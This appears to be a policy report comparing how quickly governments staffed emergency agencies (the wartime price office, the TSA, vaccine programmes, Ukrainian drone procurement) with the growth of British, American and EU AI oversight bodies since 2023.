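| Exempt farm foods | January 1942, in the act | October 1942, new law and wider ceilings | 8 months |
| Shops' costs above their ceilings | May 1942 | By June 1943, subsidies | About a year |
| Ceilings that customers could not check | May 1942 | Spring 1943, published prices | About a year |
| Lawyers outside the operating units | By summer 1942 | Between August 1943 and March 1944, single line of command | More than a year |

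In April 1943 Roosevelt ordered his agencies to "hold the line". According to *Home Front*, a newspaper's review of the year, he barred most wage increases and any increase in food price ceilings beyond the minimum the law required. Bowles said the price structure came under effective control at the end of June 1943, and that this had required subsidies at key points.

That is the best date for the start of working control. It came 37 months after Henderson's appointment and 17 months after the price control act, almost exactly the same intervals as for the Controlled Materials Plan. The match is partly coincidence, but in both cases officials had full legal power for well over a year before they had rules that worked.

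### Local boards and published prices

The OPA got its local organisation from rationing. After Pearl Harbor cut off the supply of rubber, the War Production Board delegated tyre rationing to the agency. Staff designed the programme, printed the forms and set up thousands of local boards in 29 days. Bowles admitted that the rush caused mistakes, but argued that taking six months would have left hundreds of thousands of cars and trucks off the road. Rationing of sugar, petrol and heating oil followed within the year, and by its end the staff were preparing to ration meat and canned food.

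| Date | Stage | Organisation and staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | Advisory division | One adviser with a small staff |
| Early 1942 | Agency with its own statute | About 8,000 local rationing boards |
| Summer 1942 | General freeze | 8 regional, 48 state and 25 district offices, many of the last not ready to open |
| August 1943 | After the "hold the line" order | About 5,600 boards with more than 72,000 volunteers |
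| March 1944 | Settled organisation | 161,000 workers, of whom 55,000 were paid and 106,000 were volunteers, and 5,400 boards |
| End of May 1947 | Closure | 619 employees |

The 161,000 figure is the OPA's own count, from Bowles's testimony. Nearly nine in ten of these people worked on or with the local boards, and only 3,800 worked in the national office. The number of volunteers peaked at 325,000 when the whole country had to register for new ration books. The agency hired its paid staff under the wartime civil service rules, but it could not have reached every town without volunteers.

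Volunteers became much more useful for price control in the spring of 1943, when the OPA began to publish food ceilings in dollars and cents. It sorted the shops in each community into four classes by size and type, and set one price per item for each class. A small independent shop could charge up to 26 cents for a pound of Crisco shortening, for example, and a chain store up to 24. Anyone with the list could now check a price without the shop's records from March 1942. Newspapers printed the lists, and housewives took them shopping.

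Each local board set up a price panel, which typically met once a week to hear complaints from customers and merchants. Each of the panel's assistants visited four to seven nearby shops every two or three weeks. Panels were supposed to explain the rules, while a separate enforcement department handled punishment. This division made sense because most shopkeepers were neighbours of the volunteers, and many violations came from confusion about the rules. It also let the agency's few investigators concentrate on the worst cases.

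Published prices moved the difficult work to officials in Washington, who now had to know what products such as shortening should cost. The OPA had few people who could do this, and the army was drafting some of them. In late 1942 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who ran the agency's price department, appointed a committee to train the rest of the staff. The Office of Price Administration's *A Manual of Price Control* (1943) collects the training lectures, most of them from 30 meetings held between December 1942 and March 1943. The lectures covered how to set prices, collect data from firms and write rules that inspectors could enforce. Analysts also studied statistics and accounting.

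When he opened the course, Henderson said his ideal unit for one group of products would contain an economist, a respected businessman from the trade, a young lawyer, an accountant and a specialist in commodity markets. He said the school was needed because he did not have enough such people. It opened seven months after the freeze. Some of the lectures were out of date by the time the manual came out, because price policy, unlike the army's sampling tables, changed from month to month.

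Bowles, who had run the OPA in Connecticut, came to Washington as general manager in the summer of 1943 and later became the agency's third administrator. He found that public anger had peaked just as the agency was getting its work under control. He thought the most serious cause was that businessmen felt nobody had consulted them. By March 1944 the OPA had 388 industry committees with 5,025 members, and had cut its financial reporting forms from 21 pages to 8. It had also abolished the separate legal department and assigned the lawyers to the operating units. Bowles put 46 experienced businessmen into policy jobs. Nearly all had left posts that paid several times as much, unlike the dollar-a-year men, whose companies kept paying them.

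In AI, the OPA's task most resembles supervising the thousands of hospitals, banks, schools and other organisations that use AI systems. An overseer could cover them with a few general rules, simple records, complaints from the public and local inspectors who need only modest training. Supervising the few frontier developers doesn't require many volunteers, but each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, and no volunteer could check it against a printed list. The price school is the part of the OPA's history that also applies to supervising developers, because the agency still needed specialists to set the published limits.

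### Did the controls work?

Official figures show that the cost of living rose 12.6 percent in the year before the general freeze. It then rose half a percent a month until October 1942, mostly because of foods exempt from the freeze, and did not rise at all from April 1943 to March 1944. The Oregon Secretary of State puts the rise at about 24 percent between 1939 and 1943 and only 4 percent between 1943 and 1945. Living costs rose 65 percent in the 53 months after the start of the First World War and 26 percent in the same period of the Second, although the Second took a much larger share of American output.

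Price control did not do all of this alone, since rationing, higher taxes, war bonds and wage limits also reduced what people could spend. But prices of foods that the OPA controlled from May 1942 rose 5.4 percent over roughly the next year, while those of foods it added in October rose 28 percent and those of uncontrolled foods rose 49 percent. This comparison may somewhat overstate the agency's effect, because money that people could not spend on controlled food could have raised the price of the rest.

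Most firms complied without a court order, but the OPA used its powers heavily against those that did not. Its last quarterly report, *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report for the Period Ended May 31, 1947* (1947), lists 280,724 sanctions over the agency's life, including 78,081 suits for injunctions and 13,999 federal prosecutions. Courts convicted defendants in 11,600 federal cases, 2,970 of which led to prison sentences. The agency also won 316 of the 376 challenges that the Emergency Court of Appeals or the parties had resolved by then.

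One case the OPA lost concerned clothing. Because manufacturers had stopped making cheap garments, the agency had ordered them to keep their average price at or below an earlier level. The court ruled in May 1947 that this order controlled production rather than prices, and so exceeded the agency's powers. The government had lifted most price controls six months earlier.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that, because of evasion of the controls, official price indexes understated inflation and made wartime consumers look better off than they were. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes thriving black markets in beef and petrol, counterfeit ration coupons and hijacked lorries. Meat packers stretched frankfurters with soybeans, potatoes and cracker meal. According to a popular history the article cites, the OPA charged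 one business in fifteen with illegal dealing. Its investigating force peaked at about 5,000 people, or one for every 600 businesses.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let P be the recorded price level, b the share of purchases made on the black market, m the average premium there over the legal price, and q the loss of quality as a fraction. If the index misses all of this, the true price level is

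P × (1 + bm) / (1 − q).

If people made a tenth of their purchases illegally at a 50 percent premium, and quality fell by 5 percent, true prices would be about 10.5 percent above the recorded ones.

An error of that size would not eliminate the difference between the two wars. Living costs would have risen 65 percent in the second war, as in the first, only if true prices were 31 percent above the official index. That would require, for example, people to make a quarter of all purchases at double the legal price while quality fell by 5 percent. This is hard to believe for a whole household budget, much of which went on rent.

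The record of flat living costs after April 1943 is easier to doubt. Bowles calculated that living costs would have been 9 or 10 percent higher by March 1944 if they had kept rising at their earlier rate, and hidden inflation of 10.5 percent would cancel that gain. However, evasion and loss of quality both existed before April 1943, so only the increase after that date would count. There is therefore good evidence that the controls slowed inflation, but weaker evidence that they stopped it. Quality would also have suffered without price control, because the war was taking tin, rubber and labour away from consumer goods.

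Critics also argue that the government should have raised taxes and let prices decide who got scarce goods. John Maurice Clark, an economist who advised the Office of Price Administration, answered this argument at the price school. He said this approach works for a moderate shift of resources, but a total war needs more money than any government can raise by taxes and compulsory saving. Prices of war materials would then rise far beyond what was needed to increase supply, and the first buyers would lock up the stock. Hugh Rockoff, who studied American price controls across several wars, concluded that a modern state can control prices even under great pressure, but only through "a drastic regimentation of economic life", which Americans accepted for about four years.

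### Loss of support and closure, 1945–1947

Support for the agency had recovered after the spring of 1943. According to Bowles, congressional letters to its Washington office had fallen 56 percent by March 1944, and 93 percent of housewives in a recent survey thought food rationing was fair to everyone. But much of that support depended on the war. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, consumers had savings to spend and firms wanted to raise prices. The OPA could no longer ask either to hold back for the sake of the troops.

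The price control law was due to expire on 30 June 1946. Congress passed an extension so weak that President Truman vetoed it, and the controls lapsed for 25 days. In July the cost of living rose about 6 percent and food about 14 percent. Critics could cite the jump as evidence that the controls had only hidden or postponed inflation. Supporters could answer that the delay was worthwhile, because the country had already paid for the war at the lower prices and factories were turning back to civilian goods.

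Congress reinstated price control under a weaker law on 25 July, but compliance did not recover. When controls on meat returned, farmers kept cattle off the market and shops ran short of meat. Truman lifted the meat ceilings in October, three weeks before elections in which the Republicans won both houses of Congress. He ended controls on most other goods in November.

The following March, Congress ordered the OPA to close by the end of June 1947. Other agencies took over its remaining powers over rent, sugar and rice, along with the staff who administered them. About 6,000 unfinished enforcement cases, involving more than $50 million in government claims, went to the Justice Department. Before the agency shut on 31 May, a small group of its staff wrote up how it had set prices and managed its volunteers, and filed the manuscripts with the National Archives.

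## Whether governments can still expand this fast: emergencies since 2001

The OPA had 55,000 paid employees in March 1944, nearly four years after Henderson's appointment. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, hired 56,267 airport screeners in a little over 13 months. A modern government can therefore still recruit at wartime speed, at least for a job that takes about a hundred hours to learn. The pandemic of 2020 and the war in Ukraine later tested whether officials can also judge new technology faster.

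### Airport screeners, 2001–2002

Before the September 11 attacks, airlines and airports hired private companies to search passengers. The law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took effect on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks. It gave the agency a year to place federal passenger screeners at every commercial airport, and until 31 December 2002 to do the same for baggage.

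The U.S. *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) removed most of the usual obstacles. The head of the TSA could appoint, pay and dismiss screeners "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and could issue urgent security rules without public comment. The agency also used the aviation regulator's separate systems for personnel and purchasing. Its head could not own shares in any transport or security company, which was a stricter rule than Nelson's for his dollar-a-year men.

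The act did not provide staff to run the hiring. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005) found that the TSA began with 12 employees and relied on executives on loan from companies and other agencies, many of whom knew little about federal purchasing. On 25 February 2002 the TSA hired NCS Pearson, a testing company, to recruit 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks for up to $104 million. The agency's only contracting officer was also handling many other large contracts.

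Nobody yet knew how many screeners the airports needed. Congress had capped the agency at 45,000 employees, but the TSA reported that it would need more than 60,000, according to *Transportation Security Administration* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The number also depended on how many explosives detectors each airport would get. Pearson did not receive a schedule of airports until 14 June, almost seven months after the law passed. In mid-July the TSA had only 2,475 passenger screeners, and Stefani (2002), testifying for the Transportation Department's inspector general, calculated that it would have to hire and train more than 7,600 a month. By the autumn the TSA was hiring about 5,000 a week, and it reported meeting both deadlines.

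The recruiting contract meanwhile grew to $741 million. Pearson had expected to assess 35,000 people to find 30,000 screeners, but it assessed about 328,000. The TSA wanted every applicant to live within two hours' drive of a test centre, so the company set up about 150 temporary ones, many of them in hotels. Hiring at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, cost almost $40,000 per person. Stories like this made the programme look more wasteful than the overall figures do. The contract cost about $2,260 per person assessed, against $2,970 in the original estimate, so it grew because there were more applicants, not because each assessment cost more.

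Even so, auditors could not tell whether the total was reasonable, because $298 million of the expenses lacked adequate records. Programme managers had told Pearson to continue before the contracting officer had approved the new work or added money for it. Pauling had also started work before his contract was signed, but on a much smaller project, which cost $4,250.

### Checks that the deadline could not shorten

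The TSA chose four background checks for each screener. It planned to finish the two quickest before a recruit began training and the other two afterwards.

| Check | Expected time | Unfinished on 31 May 2003, out of 53,505 screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints against FBI records | 2–3 days | 1,015 |
| Private databases, credit history and terrorist watchlists | 7–10 days | 1,570 |
| Calls to employers, schools and referees | 10–21 days | 41,076 |
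| Federal records and written inquiries | 45–70 days or longer | 35,480 |

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) reports that the TSA kept hiring when results were late, so some people started work before it had reviewed even their fingerprints. According to the review, TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from Pearson in February 2003 and found original forms for over 20,000 screeners, which the company had never sent to the federal personnel office. The review also found that the TSA spent more than $7 million on checks of people who were not on its payroll. The TSA eventually dismissed 85 screeners who were convicted felons, according to the Associated Press' *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners*.

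A congressional subcommittee then set a deadline of 1 October 2003, and the TSA largely cleared the backlog of background checks by that date, nine months after the last baggage deadline. The agency's head had described the hiring as moving at a "wartime mobilization pace" (Government Executive, *TSA chief says screener background checks complete by fall*, 2003). The vetting took almost as long again as the hiring, because the slowest check depended on replies from police departments, schools and former employers, which the TSA could not compel to respond.

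The new workforce did poorly in later tests. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. The department's inspector general, Roth (2016), called that year's results "troubling and disappointing" but could not publish the details. Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that screeners, their equipment or their procedures still failed more than half of a new set of tests in 2017.

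The 70 attempts were not a random sample, because the testers were trying to beat the system, unlike an ordinary passenger with a forgotten knife. If the sample had been random, the true detection rate would be between 1 and 12 percent. The tests also came 13 years after the hiring rush, so they show more about how hard screening is than about the rush. They still show that a state can reach full staffing on time and lack the capability the staff were meant to provide.

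### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency. Britain announced its Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April, and the United States announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. Both bodies bought vaccines in advance and helped companies develop and manufacture them, while existing regulators decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective.

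Both governments recruited leaders from industry. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired the British taskforce unpaid for about six months. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, became Warp Speed's chief adviser on a one-dollar contract. He sold his shares in Moderna, one of the companies the programme was funding, but kept his GSK shares. As a contractor, he did not have to make the financial disclosures that the law requires of senior officials. The Defense Department supplied much of the rest of Warp Speed's organisation, including a general to run logistics.

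Normally a company waits for trial results before it builds factories, because most vaccines fail. Governments removed the wait by paying for doses that they might have to throw away. Suppose that each of six vaccines has a one-in-three chance of working and that they succeed or fail independently. Backing all six instead of one raises a government's chance of getting a vaccine from 33 percent to 91 percent. But vaccines built in the same way may fail for the same reason, so Warp Speed chose its six from three different technologies.

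British spending controls were not designed for such bets, so the government had to change its rules and set up a panel of ministers to approve large sums (Research Professional News, *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel*). By December 2020 it had signed contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion (National Audit Office, *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines*, 2020). An independent review counted 357 million, which apparently included agreements that were not yet binding (described in Rees, *Report finds UK Vaccine Taskforce worked "decisively" in fight against COVID-19*, 2020).

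The American government committed $12.8 billion to an initial 600 million doses before any vaccine had authorisation, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). It used ordinary contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and limited its losses with clauses on payment and termination. Five of the six companies took money for development and in return let officials into their factories to watch production and its problems. Pfizer accepted only a purchase order, at $19.50 a dose for the first 100 million, and officials told auditors that they had less insight into its work. AI testers who depend on voluntary access might get more of it by paying for something that a developer needs.

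### Reviewing data as it arrived

Vaccine trials usually run in three phases, each larger than the one before, and companies often spend months studying the results of one before starting the next. In 2020 the phases overlapped. One company told auditors that it reviewed its second-phase data in three weeks instead of the usual six months, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Companies also relied on earlier animal studies of vaccines made with the same technology.

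Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), saved more time through rolling review, assessing each batch of data as it arrived. Suppose a company finishes its laboratory work in month 3, its manufacturing records in month 6 and its large trial in month 10. A review team needs two months for each of the first two parts and one month for the trial. If the team starts only when it has everything in month 10, it finishes in month 15. If it reviews each part on arrival, it does the same amount of work but finishes in month 11, because only the trial review is left to do after month 10.

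Regulators still required strong evidence. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. It later asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The White House held up that guidance, but the FDA published it on 6 October. The FDA had set the standard before it saw the results, which made it harder for politicians to lower it afterwards.

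Pfizer's trial recorded 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 among people who received a placebo and 8 among a similar number who received the vaccine. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). The trial's length depended on how fast people caught the disease, because the analysis needed a set number of cases. If the epidemic had spread half as fast, the wait would have roughly doubled, and no change in regulation could have prevented that. The plan also allowed early looks at the data, a practice that descends from Wald's sequential analysis.

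| Body | Founding | Days from trigger | First usable output | Days from founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | 19 November 2001 | 69 | First federal checkpoint, 30 April 2002 | 162 |
| Vaccine Taskforce | 17 April 2020 | 78 | MHRA authorises Pfizer's vaccine, 2 December 2020 | 229 |
| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May 2020 | 106 | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine, 11 December 2020 | 210 |

The main scientific sacrifice in authorising Covid-19 vaccines quickly was time to watch for harm. An ordinary American vaccine licence is based on at least six months of safety data. The early trials also left out some groups, such as pregnant women, and one company admitted that its dose might be larger than people needed. The trials were too small to reliably detect rare side effects. If 20,000 vaccinated people have no cases of a side effect, researchers can be confident only that the true rate is below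 about 1 in 7,000. In April 2021 American officials paused Janssen's vaccine after finding six cases of a severe blood clot among nearly 7 million people who had received it. They found the cases through reports collected after the vaccine's release, and AI overseers would also need to collect reports after a system's release.

Manufacturing stayed slow. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Some materials that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. Officials gave 18 supply contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, much as the OPM had done with aluminium, and lent two factories 16 Defense Department staff as quality inspectors. In March 2021 workers at a contractor's plant in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine. None reached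 the public, because the FDA had not yet cleared the plant.

Vaccine regulators already had staff, methods and the legal power to keep a vaccine off the market. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* credits Britain's existing research networks as well as its temporary taskforces. Chatham House, a British think tank, compared responses to the 2008 financial crisis, a cyberattack and the pandemic, and concluded that crises accelerate existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". The vaccines therefore show how fast an experienced regulator can work in an emergency, but they are weak evidence of how fast a government could build a regulator for AI.

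### Drones in Ukraine since 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a new Ukrainian weapon normally had to pass state trials and be formally adopted by the armed forces, which could take years. The wartime government relied heavily on a lighter procedure called admission to operation. The Defence Ministry checks a product's safety and basic performance, approves it for military use and assigns it a stock number so the forces can order it. Ukrainian officials say approval now takes weeks or a few months, but they designed the procedure and have reason to praise it, so their estimate is weaker evidence than an audit would be.

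Ukraine set up new organisations at different speeds. The Army of Drones, a programme to raise money for drones, buy them and train pilots, began in July 2022. Brave1 opened in April 2023, 14 months after the invasion. Several ministries and the General Staff set it up to give grants to inventors and arrange tests with military units. The government also let drone makers earn profits of up to 25 percent and later gave brigades their own money to buy equipment. Officials say Ukraine produced more than two million drones in 2024.

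Small drones can be approved quickly because soldiers finish testing them after approval. A crew that loses a cheap drone to jamming can tell the maker that week, and the maker can change the radio in the next batch. This only works if one failure does little damage and the people who see it can reach the designer. Neither condition would hold for an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

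Quality remained uneven. Analysts at RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming caused many of these losses, so the figure does not measure how many drones were badly made. Evidence of defects is clearer for ammunition. In late 2024 soldiers complained that 120-millimetre mortar rounds were not exploding, and the ministry withdrew about 100,000 of them. In April 2025 Ukraine's security service accused managers at a factory of supplying 120,000 defective rounds.

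Officials had sped up the approval of designs, but someone still had to inspect each batch. Every copy of an AI model is identical, but its developer can change the model or its safeguards after the test, so an overseer has to track versions instead of batches.

Ukraine also gave up some control over spending, since wartime secrecy exempted many defence purchases from open tendering. In January 2023 journalists reported that the defence ministry was paying well above shop prices for soldiers' food, and a deputy minister resigned. Parliament then required the ministry to publish the prices it paid for such supplies. In August 2025 anti-corruption investigators accused a member of parliament and several officials of buying drones and jamming equipment at prices inflated by up to 30 percent. Oversight of spending therefore continued during the war, but in these cases it came after the contracts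 were signed.

### Rules that are new since 1945

The American rules that slow agencies down date from several periods. Some already applied when Roosevelt was founding his agencies, and Congress or the president relaxed them then too.

| Rule | Origin | What leaders did in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive examinations for federal jobs | 1883 | Relaxed in 1942; waived for TSA screeners in 2001 |
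| Open competition for federal contracts | 19th century, stricter since 1984 | Waived for much war production; urgency exception for the TSA in 2002 |
| Public comment on new regulations | 1946 | Waived for urgent TSA rules |
| Background investigation of every civilian employee | 1953 | Postponed in 2002, completed in 2003 |
| Proof that a medicine works | 1962 | Kept in 2020, with shorter follow-up |

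New rules can bind even a favoured agency, and the requirement to investigate employees is one example. Wartime investigations concentrated on key posts, but a 1953 executive order extended checks of federal records to every civilian employee. The TSA's lawyers argued that its founding act exempted it from the requirement, but the Department of Homeland Security's head of personnel security disagreed, and the agency ran federal and private checks that largely duplicated each other. Vetting also delays new AI staff, no matter how quickly an agency appoints them.

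For medicines, Congress created an exception in 2004 that lets the FDA authorise an unlicensed product during a declared emergency if its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. In 2020 the agency therefore needed only guidance on how much evidence it would accept, without a new statute. This is a better model for AI than a blanket waiver because it shortens the procedure but leaves the decision to an expert body.

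Lawsuits did little to slow any of these programmes, although some followed later. In 2020 Britain bought protective equipment for hospitals through a priority lane for suppliers that ministers, members of parliament and officials had recommended. The High Court ruled the lane unlawful in January 2022. In October 2025, after the emergency was over, it ordered one supplier, PPE Medpro, to repay £122 million because the company could not show that its surgical gowns had been properly sterilised.

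But these governments were mostly paying companies, which had no reason to sue. The US government had less success when it tried to compel firms. In November 2021 the Labor Department's safety agency issued an emergency rule, without prior public comment, that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. An appeals court suspended the rule within days, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. The same day, the justices allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other providers that took federal health money.

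The wartime OPA's price ceilings, by contrast, stayed in force during court challenges. An AI overseer whose orders lacked that protection could lose months at the start of any dispute, even if it had hired its staff quickly. Conditions on government contracts would be safer in court but would apply only to developers that wanted the government's business.

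## How AI oversight bodies have grown since 2023

The governments that set out to oversee AI in 2023 had no emergency law to help them, and nothing had happened on the scale of Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks. The closest thing to a common trigger was OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. After that, Britain took under five months to found an oversight body, the United States took eleven and the European Union almost fifteen.

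| Milestone | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | February 2024 |
| First usable output | April 2024, Inspect testing software | November 2024, joint test of a Claude model with AISI | July 2025, code of practice for developers |
| Working control | Not reached | Not reached | Legal powers since August 2026, use unclear |
| Full scale | Still growing | Not reached | More than 125 of 140 planned staff in 2025 |

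The British and American bodies each took about a year to produce something outsiders could use. The Radiation Laboratory took about three months, and the TSA had its first federal checkpoint after five months. The estimate for the American body is generous, because Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the two institutes published their results, so it is unclear whether anybody acted on them.

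### Britain's taskforce and institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Its first job was partly to help Britain build and use AI. The New York Times traces the AI Safety Institute, which the taskforce became, to a Downing Street meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The meeting was on 24 May, a month after the announcement, so it explains the taskforce's turn towards safety better than its founding.

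According to the AI Security Institute's list of milestones, the taskforce reported on its "first 11 weeks" in September 2023, which puts its start in late June, two months after it was announced. In those 11 weeks it recruited an advisory board, several professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and four research partners. By the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team. On 2 November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

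By February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before their release. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024. By March 2026 it had more than 100 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The New York Times reported a total workforce of roughly 100 in May 2026, but the total is probably higher because the department counted more than 100 technical staff alone.

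These figures imply that AISI's technical staff doubled about every 13 months between May 2024 and March 2026. Bletchley Park's staff doubled every ten or eleven months, from a larger base. Over the 22 months to March 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete would have grown almost sevenfold if it doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated in late 2025. A testing body does not have to grow that fast, because one team can run the same test on every new model, but people have to build longer and harder tests as models improve.

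The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been well funded by the standards of such bodies. The New York Times puts its total government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. AISI gives its budget as £66 million a financial year. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants.

On 24 October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money would raise the annual budget by 45 percent if spread over four years and nearly double it if spread over two.

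The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. This is less of a conflict of interest than it would be at AISI, because the lab will look for dangerous pathogens rather than judge the companies' products. But the lab will probably try to hire some of the same biologists as AISI.

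### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's growth in staff and money has not given it any power over developers. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and in September 2026 it lost some of its access for 17 days. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the White House had asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews.

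Critics had already been asking for a stronger body. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators who already know each industry. That makes sense for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, because a health regulator can inspect the hospital. It does much less to stop a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack the hospital, because no industry regulator supervises criminals.

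In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in the political press whether AISI was still fit for purpose, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's research in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in British law, which included no power to see models or stop a release and no duty to report incidents. They also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

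The committee noted that the main difficulty with its proposals is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then leave the British market or release its model there late. In September the obstacle was a request from the US government. Under a British access law, the companies would have had to choose between offending the White House and breaking British law, and they might have chosen to break the law.

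Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose giving AISI more work that does not depend on early access. It could set the requirements for firms that test AI used in power grids and other critical systems, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. AISI could also develop ways to verify claims about AI systems and to trace the actions of AI agents. They think AISI is well placed because other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free testing software. They accept that ministers would have to widen its remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

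This would keep AISI useful if its access shrank again, but it wouldn't resolve the committee's main complaint, because somebody would still need the power to hold back a dangerous model. It would probably be better to give that power to another body and let AISI keep testing. Companies are already wary of showing models to the EU AI Office because it is a regulator, and AISI's testers have learned a good deal from developers who expect help in return. But the regulator would need enough technical staff to understand AISI's results, so Britain would have to recruit for both bodies from the same small pool.

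AISI's position inside a ministry also affects how it answers to Parliament. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the same MPs' committee was then called, complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute can reach ministers more easily. At the end of November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

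### CAISSI's names, money and directors

The Biden administration announced the American centre on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security risks and foreign AI. Its third name reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence".

Britain renamed its institute too, in February 2025, to mark a focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so research on loss of control continued.

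Two of CAISSI's current jobs can conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". If the centre found a popular American model dangerous, that finding would help any foreign government that wanted to restrict the model.

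The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Its $15 million for fiscal 2026 included $5 million, half of a one-off loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. The administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Unless Congress agrees or the department finds the money elsewhere, the centre's income will fall by a third when the loan ends.

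The centre has lost two directors since the spring, neither of whom lasted long. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him four days later. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that many people believe hostility to Anthropic was the reason (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced Burns and left in July after about three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure. News reports described it as a resignation, though Khanna also refers to reports that the White House forced him out.

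Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been the centre's acting director since. He also has six laboratories and many other programmes to look after, so he can give the centre only part of his time. It is hard to recruit specialists or settle disputes with other agencies before a permanent director has been chosen.

### The halt to published tests

In June 2026 reports emerged that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, protested on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published tests help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He accepted that some findings would have to stay secret, and asked for publication "to the extent possible".

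The halt was not complete at first. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. The centre's website also lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which appeared in mid-June. But Khanna complained in August that the centre's recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI plan had asked for this. He also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

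Keeping some results secret is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers, and the NSA, which now helps run the classified tests of hacking ability, rarely publishes anything. Those reasons do not apply to findings about censorship by Chinese models, which nobody could exploit. The halt also takes away much of the usable output the centre had begun to produce, because a hospital or state government choosing a model cannot act on tests it never sees.

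### Reporting to the White House

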